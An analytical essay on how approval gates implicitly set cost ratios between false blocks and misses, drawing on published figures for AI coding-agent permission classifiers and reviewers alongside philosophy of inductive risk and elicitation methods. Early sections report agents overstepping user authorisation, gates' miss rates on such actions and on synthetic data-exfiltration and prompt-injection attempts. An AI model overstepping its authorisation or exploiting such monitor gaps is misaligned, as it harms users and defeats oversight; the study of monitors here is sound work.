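Suppose a strict setting has error rates $m_1$ and $f_1$, and a looser one has $m_2$ and $f_2$, with more misses and fewer false blocks. The looser setting has the lower loss when

$$R < \frac{f_1 - f_2}{m_2 - m_1} \times \frac{1-q}{q}$$

Choosing the looser setting puts an upper limit on $R$, and choosing the stricter one puts a lower limit. If one setting makes fewer errors of both kinds, it is better at every $R$, so choosing it gives no information about costs.

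Anthropic published enough figures in March 2026 to try this on the gate for its coding agent. A quick filter first gives a yes-or-no answer, and if it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the action before deciding. The filter alone would be stricter than the two stages together.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real harmful actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
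| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full pipeline | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first column comes from 10,000 actions in employees' ordinary work. The second comes from 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised, and the third from 1,000 generated attempts to send data somewhere it shouldn't go.

Adding the second stage cuts false blocks by 8.1 percentage points and raises misses of real harmful actions by 10.4. If only these two errors mattered, preferring the full pipeline would imply

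$$R < \frac{8.1}{10.4} \times \frac{1-q}{q} \approx 0.78 \times \frac{1-q}{q}$$

A lower limit comes from comparing the pipeline with no gate at all, which would miss every harmful action and block nothing.

| Share of actions that are harmful ($q$) | Better than no gate if $R$ is above | Better than the first stage alone if $R$ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 77 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 780 |
| 0.01% | 48 | 7,800 |

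The answer depends almost entirely on $q$, and Anthropic doesn't give a figure for it. According to Anthropic, a false block leads to a single retry, after which the agent usually finds another way. Suppose a retry wastes 30 seconds. At $q$ = 1%, the full pipeline is preferable only if the average missed action does less damage than 39 minutes of retries. That limit seems low for something like deleting a team's branches. At $q$ = 0.1%, the limit is six and a half hours, which is easier to defend.

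"A single retry" also understates the loss from a false block when the first stage runs on its own. The system stops the agent and calls in the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At a false-block rate of 8.5%, a session would reach 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions, compared with 5,000 at 0.4%. If each false block causes a greater loss under the stricter setting, the upper limit, measured in retries, is higher than the one in the table.

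The estimate has bigger problems. Its two error rates come from separate datasets, but the formula needs rates for the same traffic. The 10.4-point gap is also only five or six of the 52 harmful actions. (The count can't be exact because 6.6% of 52 isn't a whole number, which Anthropic doesn't explain.) A standard 95% interval for five cases in 52 runs from about 3% to 21%, which would put the limit at $q$ = 1% between about 40 and 250. For the synthetic data leaks, the gap is 3.9 points and the limit is about 206. The two results don't necessarily contradict each other, because a gate can have different implied ratios for different kinds of harm.

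The calculation also leaves out the cost of the second stage's extra computation. A company that prefers the full pipeline pays that cost and accepts more misses, so including it would lower the limit on $R$. The amount of computation can matter a good deal. In OpenAI's tests of an automated code reviewer, a larger computing budget mostly improved calibration and reduced false alarms.

Finally, Anthropic may never have considered running the first stage alone, since its engineers tuned it as a filter. An implied ratio depends on which alternatives one compares, and Anthropic makes a similar point about the 17% miss rate. It calls the gate a substantial improvement for users who would otherwise switch off permission checks, and arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier recognised the danger but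 was wrong about whether the user had consented. They write that they have found no fix "that doesn't cost more than it gains". To judge that, they must have weighed the two kinds of error against each other, but they don't say what ratio they used.

### What the other published figures allow

Anthropic's figures from August 2026 cover misses only. The company showed 1,053 paid testers a dangerous command partway through a coding session. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, and the gate blocked 89% of the same commands. After two weeks of testing by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, Anthropic strengthened the gate, and the gate's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Without a new rate for harmless actions blocked, these figures don't give an updated ratio, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the gate became better at distinguishing dangerous actions from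 harmless ones or just stricter.

Trębacz and colleagues report figures for both errors for OpenAI's Codex reviewing agent, but at only one setting. The reviewer approves 99.1% of the actions that reach it. It catches 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the coding agent oversteps its instructions, and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections, in which text planted in a file or web page is meant to redirect the coding agent. The prompt injection test covers three types of attack, and the catch rate falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are added. The researchers also thought many of the additional misses weren't serious.

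The researchers compared the agent's approvals with actions that users had approved, so the 0.9% it refused can serve as a rough false-rejection rate. Without a second setting, the agent can be compared only with approving everything and refusing everything. Using the 90.3% catch rate, these comparisons put $R$ between about 1 and 1,000 at $q$ = 1%, and between about 10 and 10,000 at $q$ = 0.1%. These ranges are wide enough to fit almost any view of the costs.

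In OpenAI's snapshot of 720 reviewed actions, the agent refused 7. If it catches about 90% of harmful actions in real use, no more than about 1% of the 720 could have been harmful, because a larger share would have led to more refusals. This estimate relies on synthetic test cases and very few refusals, but it suggests that 1% is a high value of $q$ for gates of this sort, at least inside OpenAI.

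The 17% and 9.7% figures can't be used to rank the two companies' gates, because one comes from real incidents and the other from synthetic ones. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran the same prompt-injection tests on both products. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's reviewing agent. But even with auto mode off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test mostly measures how well the models resist manipulation and can't be used to estimate a gate's miss rate.

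### What a target or a rule implies

Readers can use Pollanen's October 2026 paper on release gates to work out the cost ratios implied by a target and by a rule. The main example keeps the assumed error rates of the 12-test gate described earlier (flawed models pass a test 30% of the time, and good ones fail it 5% of the time), but the company has 1,000 flawed models and 10 good ones.

Pollanen proves that requiring more passes always raises precision, as long as the tests are equally correlated for good and flawed models. The proof groups models by the exact number of tests they pass. Groups that pass more tests contain a larger share of good models. Raising the requirement by one removes the accepted group with the smallest share, so the share of good models among those remaining goes up. A team that cares only about precision will therefore always require every test to pass, however many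 good models it loses, which in effect assigns zero loss to rejecting a good model.

The same grouping gives the implied ratio. Releasing a group is worthwhile if the good models in it outnumber the flawed ones by more than $R$ to 1. The last column below, calculated from Pollanen's assumptions, shows the range of $R$ for which each gate is best with 20 independent tests.

| Passes required out of 20 | Good models kept, out of 10 | Precision | Implied $R$ |
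|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10.0 | 99.6% | 0.01 to 0.6 |
| 16 | 10.0 | 99.9% | 0.6 to 27 |
| 17 | 9.8 | over 99.9% | 27 to 1,180 |
| 20 | 3.6 | over 99.9% | 2.3 million to 100 million |

The bottom row is the pass-all rule. Requiring 20 passes instead of 19 loses almost four good models in each run of the whole process and prevents about two flawed releases in a million runs. The stricter rule makes sense only if one flawed release is at least 2.3 million times as bad as one lost good model.

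The top row is more surprising because its implied cost ratio is below 0.6, not the 99 that "99% precision" might suggest. At that ratio, a flawed release counts as less serious than a lost good model. Requiring 15 passes is the most lenient way to meet the 99% precision target, and Pollanen recommends the most lenient gate that meets the target because it keeps the most good models. The ratio is so low because precision is an average over everything the gate releases. About 62% of the models that pass exactly 15 tests are flawed, but they are too few to affect the average much. A team that thinks a flawed release is 10 times as bad as a lost good model should require 16 passes, even though 15 meets the target.

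These figures change if the tests tend to make the same mistakes. With a correlation of 0.3 between the underlying test scores, requiring all 20 passes gives a precision of only 85.6% and implies an $R$ between 0.8 and 5.9. If $R$ is above 5.9, the team should release nothing. So the same written rule can imply a ratio of a few million or about 1, depending on a correlation that the team may never have measured.

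A team with correlated tests can still reach 99% under the pass-all rule by adding tests. The next table shows what the team gives up by aiming for 99% instead of 90%. The last two columns are calculated from Pollanen's figures.

| Correlation | Tests needed for 90% | Tests needed for 99% | Good models kept, out of 10 | Flawed releases avoided | 99% is worthwhile if $R$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
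| 0 | 6 | 8 | 7.4 falls to 6.6 | 0.66 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 25 | 74 | 5.1 falls to 3.0 | 0.53 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 272 | 5,182 | 3.2 falls to 1.0 | 0.34 | 6.4 |

Tightening a target by a step loses some good cases and prevents some bad ones. The number of good cases lost divided by the number of bad ones prevented is the break-even $R$, the lowest at which the step is worth taking. The target is 99% in every row, but the break-even $R$ is about six times as high in the last row as in the first. With a correlation of 0.5, the company needs 5,182 tests and keeps fewer than one good model in ten. A company with an $R$ of 50 would still come out ahead, at least before paying for 4,910 extra tests.

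It is also hard to confirm that a gate meets such a target. Pollanen describes a way to certify a gate from labelled examples without relying on the mathematical model. For a 99% target with 100 flawed models per good one, a team choosing from 20 candidate gates would need about 221,000 flawed examples, and the chosen gate would have to let none of them through. This figure assumes the team has already shown that the gate keeps at least 30% of good models. Few teams will have that many flawed examples, so a stated target of 99% may be only an aspiration.

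Some targets cap one type of error and leave out the other. Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, study systems that revise an answer repeatedly until a checker is satisfied. Their method limits the chance of releasing an answer on tasks the system can't reliably solve. It compares each score with the scores of earlier wrong answers that fooled the checker, and releases an answer only when the accumulated evidence passes a set level, which is 20 for a 5% cap. Cho and Sun point out that a system that never released anything would meet the cap, so they also look at how often the method releases answers on tasks the system can solve. That rate is needed to work out how much useful output is lost to the cap.

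### Gates that follow a written policy

When a language model gives the verdict, the gate may have only instructions in ordinary language, with no threshold or test count. OpenAI's reviewing agent is meant to stop actions that could cause serious or hard-to-reverse harm, taking the user's intentions into account. Anthropic's classifier works from a fixed template, more than twenty default block rules and a short list of exceptions, parts of which users can edit. In such a policy, words like "serious" take the place of a cost ratio, and their weight depends on how the model interprets them. Flores and colleagues object to leaving this kind of judgement to statistical models in performance measures, and the objection seems at least as strong here.

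Small changes in wording can matter. The two stages of Anthropic's gate receive the same input except for the final instruction, which tells the first stage to "err on the side of blocking" and the second to reason carefully. The first stage's instruction presumably explains some of the gap between 8.5% and 0.4% false blocks, but the second stage also has room to reason, and the published figures don't separate the two effects. By August, Anthropic had also added "hard denies", categories such as sending secrets outside the organisation that the classifier should never approve. Within those categories, no number of false rejections would justify one false approval, so the implied ratio has no upper limit.

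An obvious remedy is to write the costs into the prompt. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) tested this on code review in *When Policies Change Probabilities*. They took 360 issues from Python projects, each with one AI-written patch that had passed a set of automated tests and one that had failed it. Four language models estimated the probability that each patch would fail and decided whether to accept or reject it.

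In one version of the prompt, accepting a bad patch and rejecting a good one each had a loss of 1, and the cutoff for rejection was a failure probability of 50% or more. In the other, accepting a bad patch had a loss of 10, and the cutoff was 9.1%. The prompts were otherwise identical, including the evidence about the patch, so the higher loss should have changed the reviewer's decision but not its estimate of the failure probability.

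The probabilities moved anyway. The largest average shift was for GPT-5.5 in Codex, which put the chance of failure 9.6 percentage points lower when told that failures were more costly. These averages understate the movement because increases and decreases cancel out. Ignoring direction, the typical change was between 13.6 and 16.9 points, depending on the reviewer. Part of that is noise, because the models' answers also vary when the same prompt is repeated. On a smaller set of repeated prompts, the new costs moved the probabilities by 3.8 to 6.8 points more than repetition did for three of the reviewers. For DeepSeek the excess was 2.0 points, too small to distinguish from noise.

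The table shows the effect on decisions. Losses are per issue at a ratio of 10, and rejecting every patch would give a loss of 1. The last column is calculated from the reviewers' losses.

| Reviewer | Average shift in reported probability | Loss from the reviewer's decisions | Loss with the 9.1% cutoff applied to its equal-cost probabilities | Decisions beat rejecting everything only if $R$ is below |
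|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −6.8 points | 2.55 | 1.13 | 3.9 |
| Grok-4.3 | +0.1 points | 1.37 | 1.00 | 7.3 |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | −7.9 points | 2.48 | 1.01 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | −9.6 points | 3.74 | 1.08 | 2.7 |

The cost ratio written in a prompt isn't necessarily the one the gate applies. The prompt set the cost ratio $R$ at 10, and all four reviewers did worse than a gate that rejects everything. Even if GPT-5.5's whole loss of 3.74 came from accepting bad patches, it must have accepted 0.374 of them per issue, which is better than rejecting everything only if $R$ is below 1/0.374, or 2.7. Its decisions would make sense only at a ratio much lower than 10.

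Three of the reviewers followed the printed cutoff in 88% to 98% of cases, so most of the error came from the probabilities, and the 2.7 figure doesn't show that the model weighs a bad patch that lightly. Mistral sometimes seems to have taken its probability from the instructions. In one set of 80 cases, it reported exactly the printed cutoff 37 times, and it never did so in the matching cases without that number. Kudum and colleagues can't tell whether it copied the number or chose a decision first and then a probability to match. They also changed the costs and the cutoff together, so the effect of each is unknown.

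Half the patches in the study were bad by design. If only 10% of a project's patches were bad and the reviewers' error rates stayed the same, the limits in the last column would be nine times as high, and all four would be above 10. The comparison with rejecting everything therefore doesn't carry over to ordinary code review. The shift in probabilities is a more general worry, because a company that changes the costs in its prompt may unknowingly change its risk estimates too.

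Kudum and colleagues recommend asking the model for a probability without mentioning costs, then applying the cutoff in ordinary code. Anyone can then read $R$ from the cutoff. They built a version that also used a second model's risk score. With equal costs, it accepted 58% to 68% of patches, and its loss of 0.69 to 0.85 was lower than the loss from rejecting everything. At a ratio of 10, it accepted none, because neither model could separate good patches from bad ones well enough to bring any patch's estimated risk below 9.1%.

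## Why choosing the constants is a value judgement

Engineers can't get the ratio of the loss constants from test results, but they might hope to take it from a neutral source, such as statistical convention or good scientific practice. Philosophers have argued since the late 1940s about whether scientists can avoid a similar choice. The debate is named after Carl Hempel's term "inductive risk", the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

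### The argument from inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the best-known version of the argument. Others had already pointed out that people value having a science at all, and that scientists choose which problems to study. Rudner thought these points too weak, because a defender of value-free science can reply that both choices come before the scientific work begins. His own argument is about the work itself:

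1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be, "in the typically ethical sense".
5. So scientists, as part of their job, make value judgements.

Rudner compares a drug that may contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that may be defective. Suppose that tests leave a 1% chance of a fault in each case. The approval threshold is 1/(1+$R$), which expresses premise 4 numerically. If $R$ is 10 for the buckles, the threshold is 9.1%, so the manufacturer should ship them. If $R$ is 10,000 for the drug, the threshold is 0.01%, so the manufacturer should hold it back.

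Following a convention is still a choice. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the three significance levels then in common use, and that they have no rigid theoretical justification. The same is true of a software package's default 50% cutoff.

For a gate, the hypothesis is "this action is safe". Rudner's critics mostly attack premise 1, but it is hard to deny for a gate, since all a gate does is approve or block. Premise 4 is easier to question. A payments firm that loses $500 on a missed fraud and $10 on a false alarm can take both amounts from its accounts and set $R$ to 50, but someone still has to decide that the firm's money is the right measure of how bad an error is. If the firm bears all the losses, that decision may be a commercial preference, and "ethical" seems too strong a word for it, but the word fits once customers or strangers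 bear some of the loss.

Rudner wanted scientists to be precise about which value judgements they were making. He thought that making them "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly" left part of scientific method out of control. He didn't claim that scientists consciously weigh these consequences.

### Reporting probabilities and leaving the decision to others

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected premise 1. He argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and let other people decide what to do about them.

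His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. The hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" doesn't specify whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys. The same probability could be high enough for a vet but too low for a physician, so a scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all will serve one of them badly. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would be too strict for the vet. If the scientist reports the probability instead, each of them can apply their own values to it.

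Jeffrey's proposal moves the value judgement from the scientist to the user. An approval gate does both the scientist's job and the user's and, like the physician, has to act, so the proposal can't free it of values.

Separating the risk estimate from the approval decision is still good advice for building an approval system. Suppose the same risk model covers a throwaway test server and a live customer database, and gives a 3% chance of harm for a deletion on either. A team with an $R$ of 10 for the test server and 1,000 for the database should approve the first deletion and block the second. If the model outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", its builders have already applied one ratio to both. Separating the two steps also avoids the problem in the code-review experiment, where changing the losses in the prompt shifted the models' probabilities.

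How results are reported matters too. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by examining how they have to communicate their results. Payment scores raise a similar problem, because a merchant who sees only Stripe's label "high risk" gets Stripe's cutoff along with the estimate.

Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% accepts the hypothesis that it is 3%, and so must again decide whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses of any kind, including those about probabilities, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view. In *Inductive risk*, Dressel considers an idealised Bayesian scientist, who holds degrees of belief and updates them by the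 rules of probability. He argues that inductive risk doesn't show that this "perfect scientist" has to make non-scientific value judgements.

That may be right about the ideal reasoner, but a team building a gate has to stop testing at some point and start using its risk model. Stopping after 1,000 cases instead of 100,000 leaves a larger chance that the estimates are badly off, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the gate controls. Sullivan argues along these lines in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that inductive risk raises the standard for validating a model whose workings people can't inspect.

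Researchers make the same kind of judgement when they draw conclusions from tests. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a contest in which models predicted people's life outcomes, mostly poorly. If researchers wrongly conclude that life outcomes are hard to predict, governments may pass up more effective and consistent policies. If they wrongly conclude the opposite, governments may waste money on algorithms and harm the people those algorithms were supposed to help. The paper holds that weighing these risks inevitably involves value judgements. A company has to weigh similar risks when it concludes from a benchmark that its gate can replace human reviewers.

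### Levi's scientific standards

In *On the Seriousness of Mistakes*, Levi (1962) argued, somewhat tentatively, that a scientist can accept a hypothesis simply by coming to believe it, without acting on it in pursuit of some practical goal. The weights on the two errors can then reflect scientific values, which Levi kept distinct from ethical and economic ones.

Seidenfeld's *A retrospective on Isaac Levi* describes the theory Levi later built on this idea. An inquirer wants beliefs that are both true and informative. These aims conflict, because the safest way to avoid error is to believe very little. A number $b$ between 0 and 1, the "index of boldness", sets how much risk of error the inquirer accepts in exchange for more information. Given $k$ possible answers to a question, the inquirer rejects every answer with a probability below $b/k$ and believes that the truth is among the rest.

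A gate's question has two answers, "harmful" and "safe". With $b = 0.1$, the cutoff is 0.1/2, or 5%. The inquirer believes an action is safe if the chance of harm is below 5%, believes it is harmful if the chance is above 95%, and suspends judgement in between.

This resembles a gate with a wide review band, except that $b$ doesn't depend on what happens if the action goes wrong. It is the same for deleting a temporary file as for deleting the only copy of a hospital's records. A gate that approved everything below 5% would implicitly set $R$ to 19 in both cases. Suspending judgement isn't neutral for a gate either, because the action doesn't run while the gate waits. Levi could accept all of this, since he distinguished believing from acting. A research team might well use his standards to decide whether to believe that one classifier is more accurate than another, but those standards don't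 give the gate a cost ratio.

### Judgements inside the label "harmful"

Jeffrey's division of labour assumes that the probability itself is free of values. Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that values enter earlier, when scientists choose methods, classify data and interpret results.

Her main example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who gave rats dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, to see whether they caused cancer. Pathologists have examined the same slides of the female rats' livers at least three times: for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and for the paper industry in 1990. Their tumour counts differed. In 1990, seven pathologists using new classification rules still couldn't agree and settled cases by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after the 1990 reading.

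A pathologist who counts every borderline growth as non-cancerous will tend to make dioxins look safer than they are, and one who counts them all as malignant will do the opposite. Hiding which rats received which dose would normally reduce the problem, but here the higher doses had left visible liver damage, and most of the borderline growths were in the rats that received them.

People who label past actions for a gate face similar choices. Suppose a team has records of 1,000 deletions like the one an agent now proposes. Ten clearly destroyed work that people needed, and another 20 are borderline, for instance because someone could rebuild the lost work in an afternoon. The estimated risk is 1% if the labellers count only the clear cases and 3% if they also count the borderline ones. With $R$ at 50, the threshold is 2.0%, so the gate approves the deletion under the first set of labels and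 blocks it under the second.

Labellers might also mark borderline cases as harmful because they think false approvals are serious. The ratio of 50 then applies the same caution a second time.

Some borderline cases are uncertain because nobody knows exactly what happened, as with an ambiguous growth on a slide, and more evidence can settle them. In others, everyone knows that a colleague lost an afternoon's work, but people disagree about whether to call it harm, and more evidence won't settle that.

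I think this weakens the separation between probabilities and constants but does not remove it. A team can label what happened, such as "deleted files that had no other copy", and let the constants represent the severity. It can also run the calculation with the borderline cases counted each way. In the example above, the decision is the same under both sets of labels if $R$ is below 32 or above 99, so only people whose ratio is in between need to argue about the labels. But someone still has to choose which kinds of outcome to record, and a loss that nobody records never enters the probability. *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (Hicks, Magnus and Wright, 2019) argues more generally, against a defence of value-free risk assessment, that inquiry involves some trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

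Douglas holds that values can affect how much evidence someone should demand before accepting a claim, but they can't stand in for evidence that the claim is true. For a gate, a large $C_{FA}$ is a good reason to block an action with a 2% chance of harm, but not a reason to believe that the chance is 10%.

### Losses with no common unit

Even if someone has to choose $R$, a single ratio may be the wrong thing to choose, because it requires measuring both errors on one scale, and some losses don't seem to share a scale.

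Flores and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer screening, where a missed cancer can mean death and a false alarm can lead to treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Anyone who measures a screening model by its accuracy treats the two mistakes as equally bad. On a scale where death is 1 and the side effect is $s$, an unnecessary treatment adds a loss of $s$. A missed cancer adds a loss of $1-s$, because a man treated for a real cancer also suffers the side effect. The two losses are equal when $s$ is ½, so anyone using accuracy treats erectile dysfunction as half as bad as death. Flores and colleagues object that this oversimplifies the outcomes and ignores differences between patients.

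A defender of expected loss can reply that the doctors still have to decide which men to treat. Any cutoff trades deaths against side effects, and if the doctors don't say how many side effects they would accept to prevent one death, the software's default determines it.

The reply is weaker as an account of what people value. Suppose someone can't say whether leaking one medical record is worse than wasting 500 hours of people's work. If the two were exactly equally bad, one more wasted hour would make the waste worse than the leak. But often the person still can't say which is worse after adding one hour, or even 50. This suggests a range of ratios with no correct value inside it, rather than a precise ratio the person has failed to work out.

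In his later work, as Seidenfeld explains, Levi represented unresolved conflicts with a set of values and counted an option as admissible if it is best under at least one of them. If $R$ could be anything from 20 to 200, the threshold could be anything from 4.8% down to 0.5%. Approving is the only admissible choice below 0.5%, blocking is the only one above 4.8%, and both are admissible in between. The same method can represent a group whose members hold different values.

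The gate still has to handle cases between 0.5% and 4.8%, and whatever it does with them implies some ratio. A cutoff of 1.6%, for instance, implies a ratio of about 60, even if the gate's builders chose it only because they needed a rule.

### Rights as limits

Some harms seem to call for a limit rather than a loss to be weighed against benefits. Douglas notes that experimenting on people without their consent is unethical because of what it does to them, and that concern overrides whatever scientists might learn. A hospital might likewise decide that an agent must never send a patient's records to strangers, however much time it would save.

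Taken literally, such a limit makes $C_{FA}$ infinite and the threshold zero. Almost any outgoing message has some tiny chance of containing a patient's details, so the gate would block nearly all of them. In practice, the hospital has to pick a probability at which blocking starts. If it picks 0.1%, the implied $R$ is 999. Lowering the cutoff to 0.05% would prevent a few more leaks but block more harmless messages. A hospital that stays at 0.1% accepts those extra leaks in exchange for letting more harmless messages through.

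This is right, but no fixed pair of constants can reproduce a limit. Suppose a message becomes ten times as valuable to the sender, perhaps because a contract depends on it. $C_{FR}$ rises from 1 to 10, $R$ falls from 999 to 99.9, and a gate that minimises expected loss raises its threshold from 0.1% to about 1%. A gate that enforces a limit stays at 0.1%. The first gate would stay there only if $C_{FA}$ also rose tenfold, as though the leak had become worse for the patient because the sender had more to gain.

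Limiting the risk per message doesn't remove the need for a value judgement. If the gate approves 10,000 messages a year that each carry a 0.1% risk, about 10 of them will leak records. A hospital that regards each leak as a violation of someone's rights also has to decide how many violations a year are too many. Blocking a message can violate a right too, for instance if the message warns a patient about a dangerous prescription. When approving and blocking might each violate a right, a rule that forbids both violations gives no answer, and the hospital still has to weigh one against the other.

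### Rare and irreversible losses

Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, why they thought that probability was high enough, and whether they had asked themselves the question in that form. A gate's errors seldom have stakes this high, but some could destroy a company or kill people.

Expected loss accounts for rare disasters. If an action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a loss equal to 5 million false rejections, the expected loss from approving it is 5 false rejections. The expected loss from blocking it is about 1, so the gate should block it.

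Cui and colleagues object that expected error is "risk-neutral", meaning that it adds no penalty when a given average loss comes from one enormous loss instead of many small ones. Suppose one gate causes 10,000 minor interruptions every year, each counted as a loss of 1. Another causes no losses in 99 years out of 100, and a loss of 1 million in the remaining year. Both average 10,000 a year, so their expected error is the same.

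One answer is that if the second gate seems worse, 1 million understates how bad the disaster is. Jeffrey makes a similar point about money. Someone 80% sure of winning should accept an even bet of $1, but a person of moderate means might sensibly refuse the same bet at $1,000, because losing $1,000 can be more than a thousand times as bad as losing $1. The constants should measure how bad the loss is, so the team should raise the figure above 1 million.

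Comparing average losses works if someone can estimate the probability of a disaster. To show with 95% confidence that a disaster happens less than once in a million actions, a team needs about 3 million actions without one. Suppose the team knows only that the chance is between one in 100 million and one in a million. If the loss is set at 5 million for a disaster and 1 for blocking, the average loss from approving is between 0.05 and 5, so the team can't tell whether approving or blocking is better.

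The choice of performance measure can help a little. Flores and colleagues show that log loss, a score that heavily penalises confident mistakes, puts more weight on extreme cost ratios than the Brier score does. Log loss gives thresholds between 0.1% and 1% as much weight as those between 1% and about 9%, while the Brier score gives the lower range about a ninth as much weight as the higher one. But a model that does well on log loss may still be wrong about events too rare to appear in the test data.

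Averages are also reliable guides only over many repetitions. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) points out that a deployed system handles a finite number of cases, so its actual loss can be much larger than its expected loss even if the model is the best available. If one bad year bankrupts a company, it can't use later good years to offset the loss.

A single $R$ is also a problem when many gates share a model, because adding up a constant for each error assumes that each error is equally bad whatever other errors occur. If the same classifier approves the same faulty update at 1,000 hospitals on the same day, patients can't go to another hospital nearby, so the result is worse than 1,000 separate failures spread over several years. Someone could assign a loss to the combined outcome, but a constant for each action couldn't represent it.

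The traditional alternative to averaging is minimax, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. For a gate with $C_{FA}$ larger than $C_{FR}$, that means blocking everything, however unlikely the harm. Jeffrey thought minimax was extremely pessimistic, because it chooses as if nature were an opponent who knows what people fear. He still thought maximum caution was sometimes right, but admitted that nobody had explained when. Such caution seems most defensible when the harm is irreversible, its probability is unknown and waiting does little harm, as when an agent can make a backup before it deletes anything. Minimax is much less helpful when blocking could also be disastrous, as with an urgent security fix.

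## Asking people for a cost ratio: methods and two criminal-justice cases

Neither test results nor statistical convention can supply a cost ratio, so a team that needs one has to get it from people, a process called elicitation. Because few people have such a number ready, their answers depend partly on how the team asks. A probation department in Philadelphia and a police force in Durham, England, both chose ratios for tools that forecast serious crime, and the published error counts show the results.

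### Five ways to ask

Suppose a company wants a ratio for a gate that decides whether a coding agent may delete branches on a shared server. A false approval destroys work that somebody needs, while a false rejection leaves somebody to delete a useless branch by hand.

| Method | Sample question | Sample answer | Cost ratio $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ratio | If blocking a harmless deletion counts as 1, how bad is a deletion that destroys needed work? | 40 | 40 |
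| Trade-off | How many extra harmless deletions would you block to prevent one harmful one? | 40 | 40 |
| Indifference probability | At what chance of destroying needed work would running the deletion and blocking it seem equally good? | 2% | 49 |
| Choice between error tables | On the same 10,000 deletions, gate A makes 10 false approvals and 300 false rejections. Gate B makes 20 and 100. Which do you prefer? | Gate A | Above 20 |
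| Expert panel | What are your lowest, highest and best estimates of the ratio, and why? You can revise them after seeing the other answers. | 10, 100 and 40 | 40, before any revision |

The direct question is quick, but it makes it easy for people to answer with a round number they haven't connected to any consequence. The trade-off question is more concrete, as long as it includes the word "extra". Without that word, people may think they are being asked how many false rejections there should be in total for each false approval, which is a different quantity.

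In the indifference question, respondents state the approval threshold directly. At low probabilities, a small error in the answer changes the ratio a lot. An answer of 1% gives a ratio of 99, 2% gives 49 and 5% gives 19. Someone who thinks of all three probabilities as "very unlikely" could produce any of these ratios.

People can choose between error tables without having to produce a number. Gate A in the example makes 10 fewer false approvals and 200 more false rejections, so anyone who prefers it must think a false approval is more than 20 times as bad as a false rejection. A second pair with a break-even of 50 would narrow the range further. Machine-learning researchers call this metric elicitation. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) chooses the pairs by binary search, so that each answer rules out half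 of the remaining possibilities. If $R$ could be anything from 1 to 1,000, five consistent answers on a logarithmic scale leave a range whose top is about 24% above its bottom. But a careless first answer can confine the search to the wrong half of the range.

A structured panel collects answers from several people. In the Delphi method, the members answer privately, a facilitator shows everyone the anonymous answers and reasons, and the members answer again. This makes it harder for the most senior person to set the number, but someone still has to combine the final answers. If three members settle on ratios of 5, 20 and 500, the median is 20, the ordinary average is 175 and the geometric mean is 37. Averaging the three corresponding approval thresholds instead gives 7.2%, which implies a ratio of 13. The company could defend any of these four ratios as the panel's view.

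An easy check is to ask the same person both for the ratio directly and for the risk at which they would be indifferent. Someone who gives a ratio of 40 should be indifferent at a risk of about 2.4%. If they say 10%, which implies a ratio of 9, at least one of the answers doesn't reflect a settled view, and averaging the two would hide this.

### How the question changes the answer

Some of the most relevant evidence on wording comes from psychiatric discharge decisions, which have the same structure as a gate's decisions. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (2000), Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor described a patient to experienced clinicians. When told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, 41% of the clinicians refused to discharge him, but only 21% refused when told that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing one. Refusing at a 20%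 risk makes sense only if $R$ is above 4, so the change of format roughly halved the share of clinicians who acted as though $R$ was that high. The clinicians' values presumably didn't change, but the first wording may make it easier to picture 20 violent people.

Slovic and Monahan (1995), in *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, found that people's estimates of the chance that a patient would harm someone depended strongly on the form of the response scale. An indifference question with options from 0% to 100% may therefore produce a different ratio from one with options from 0% to 5%.

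The format matters more to people who are less skilled with numbers. Peters, Västfjäll and colleagues (2006), in *Numeracy and Decision Making*, gave a similar description to people who had taken a short numeracy test. The less numerate rated the patient as riskier when they read "10 out of 100" than when they read "10%", while the more numerate gave about the same rating either way.

These experiments measured judgements of risk and decisions about patients, not cost ratios, so they don't show how much an elicited $R$ would change. But all the questions in the table use numbers of this kind, so the answers are probably affected too. Showing everyone the same risk as both a count and a percentage seems a sensible precaution.

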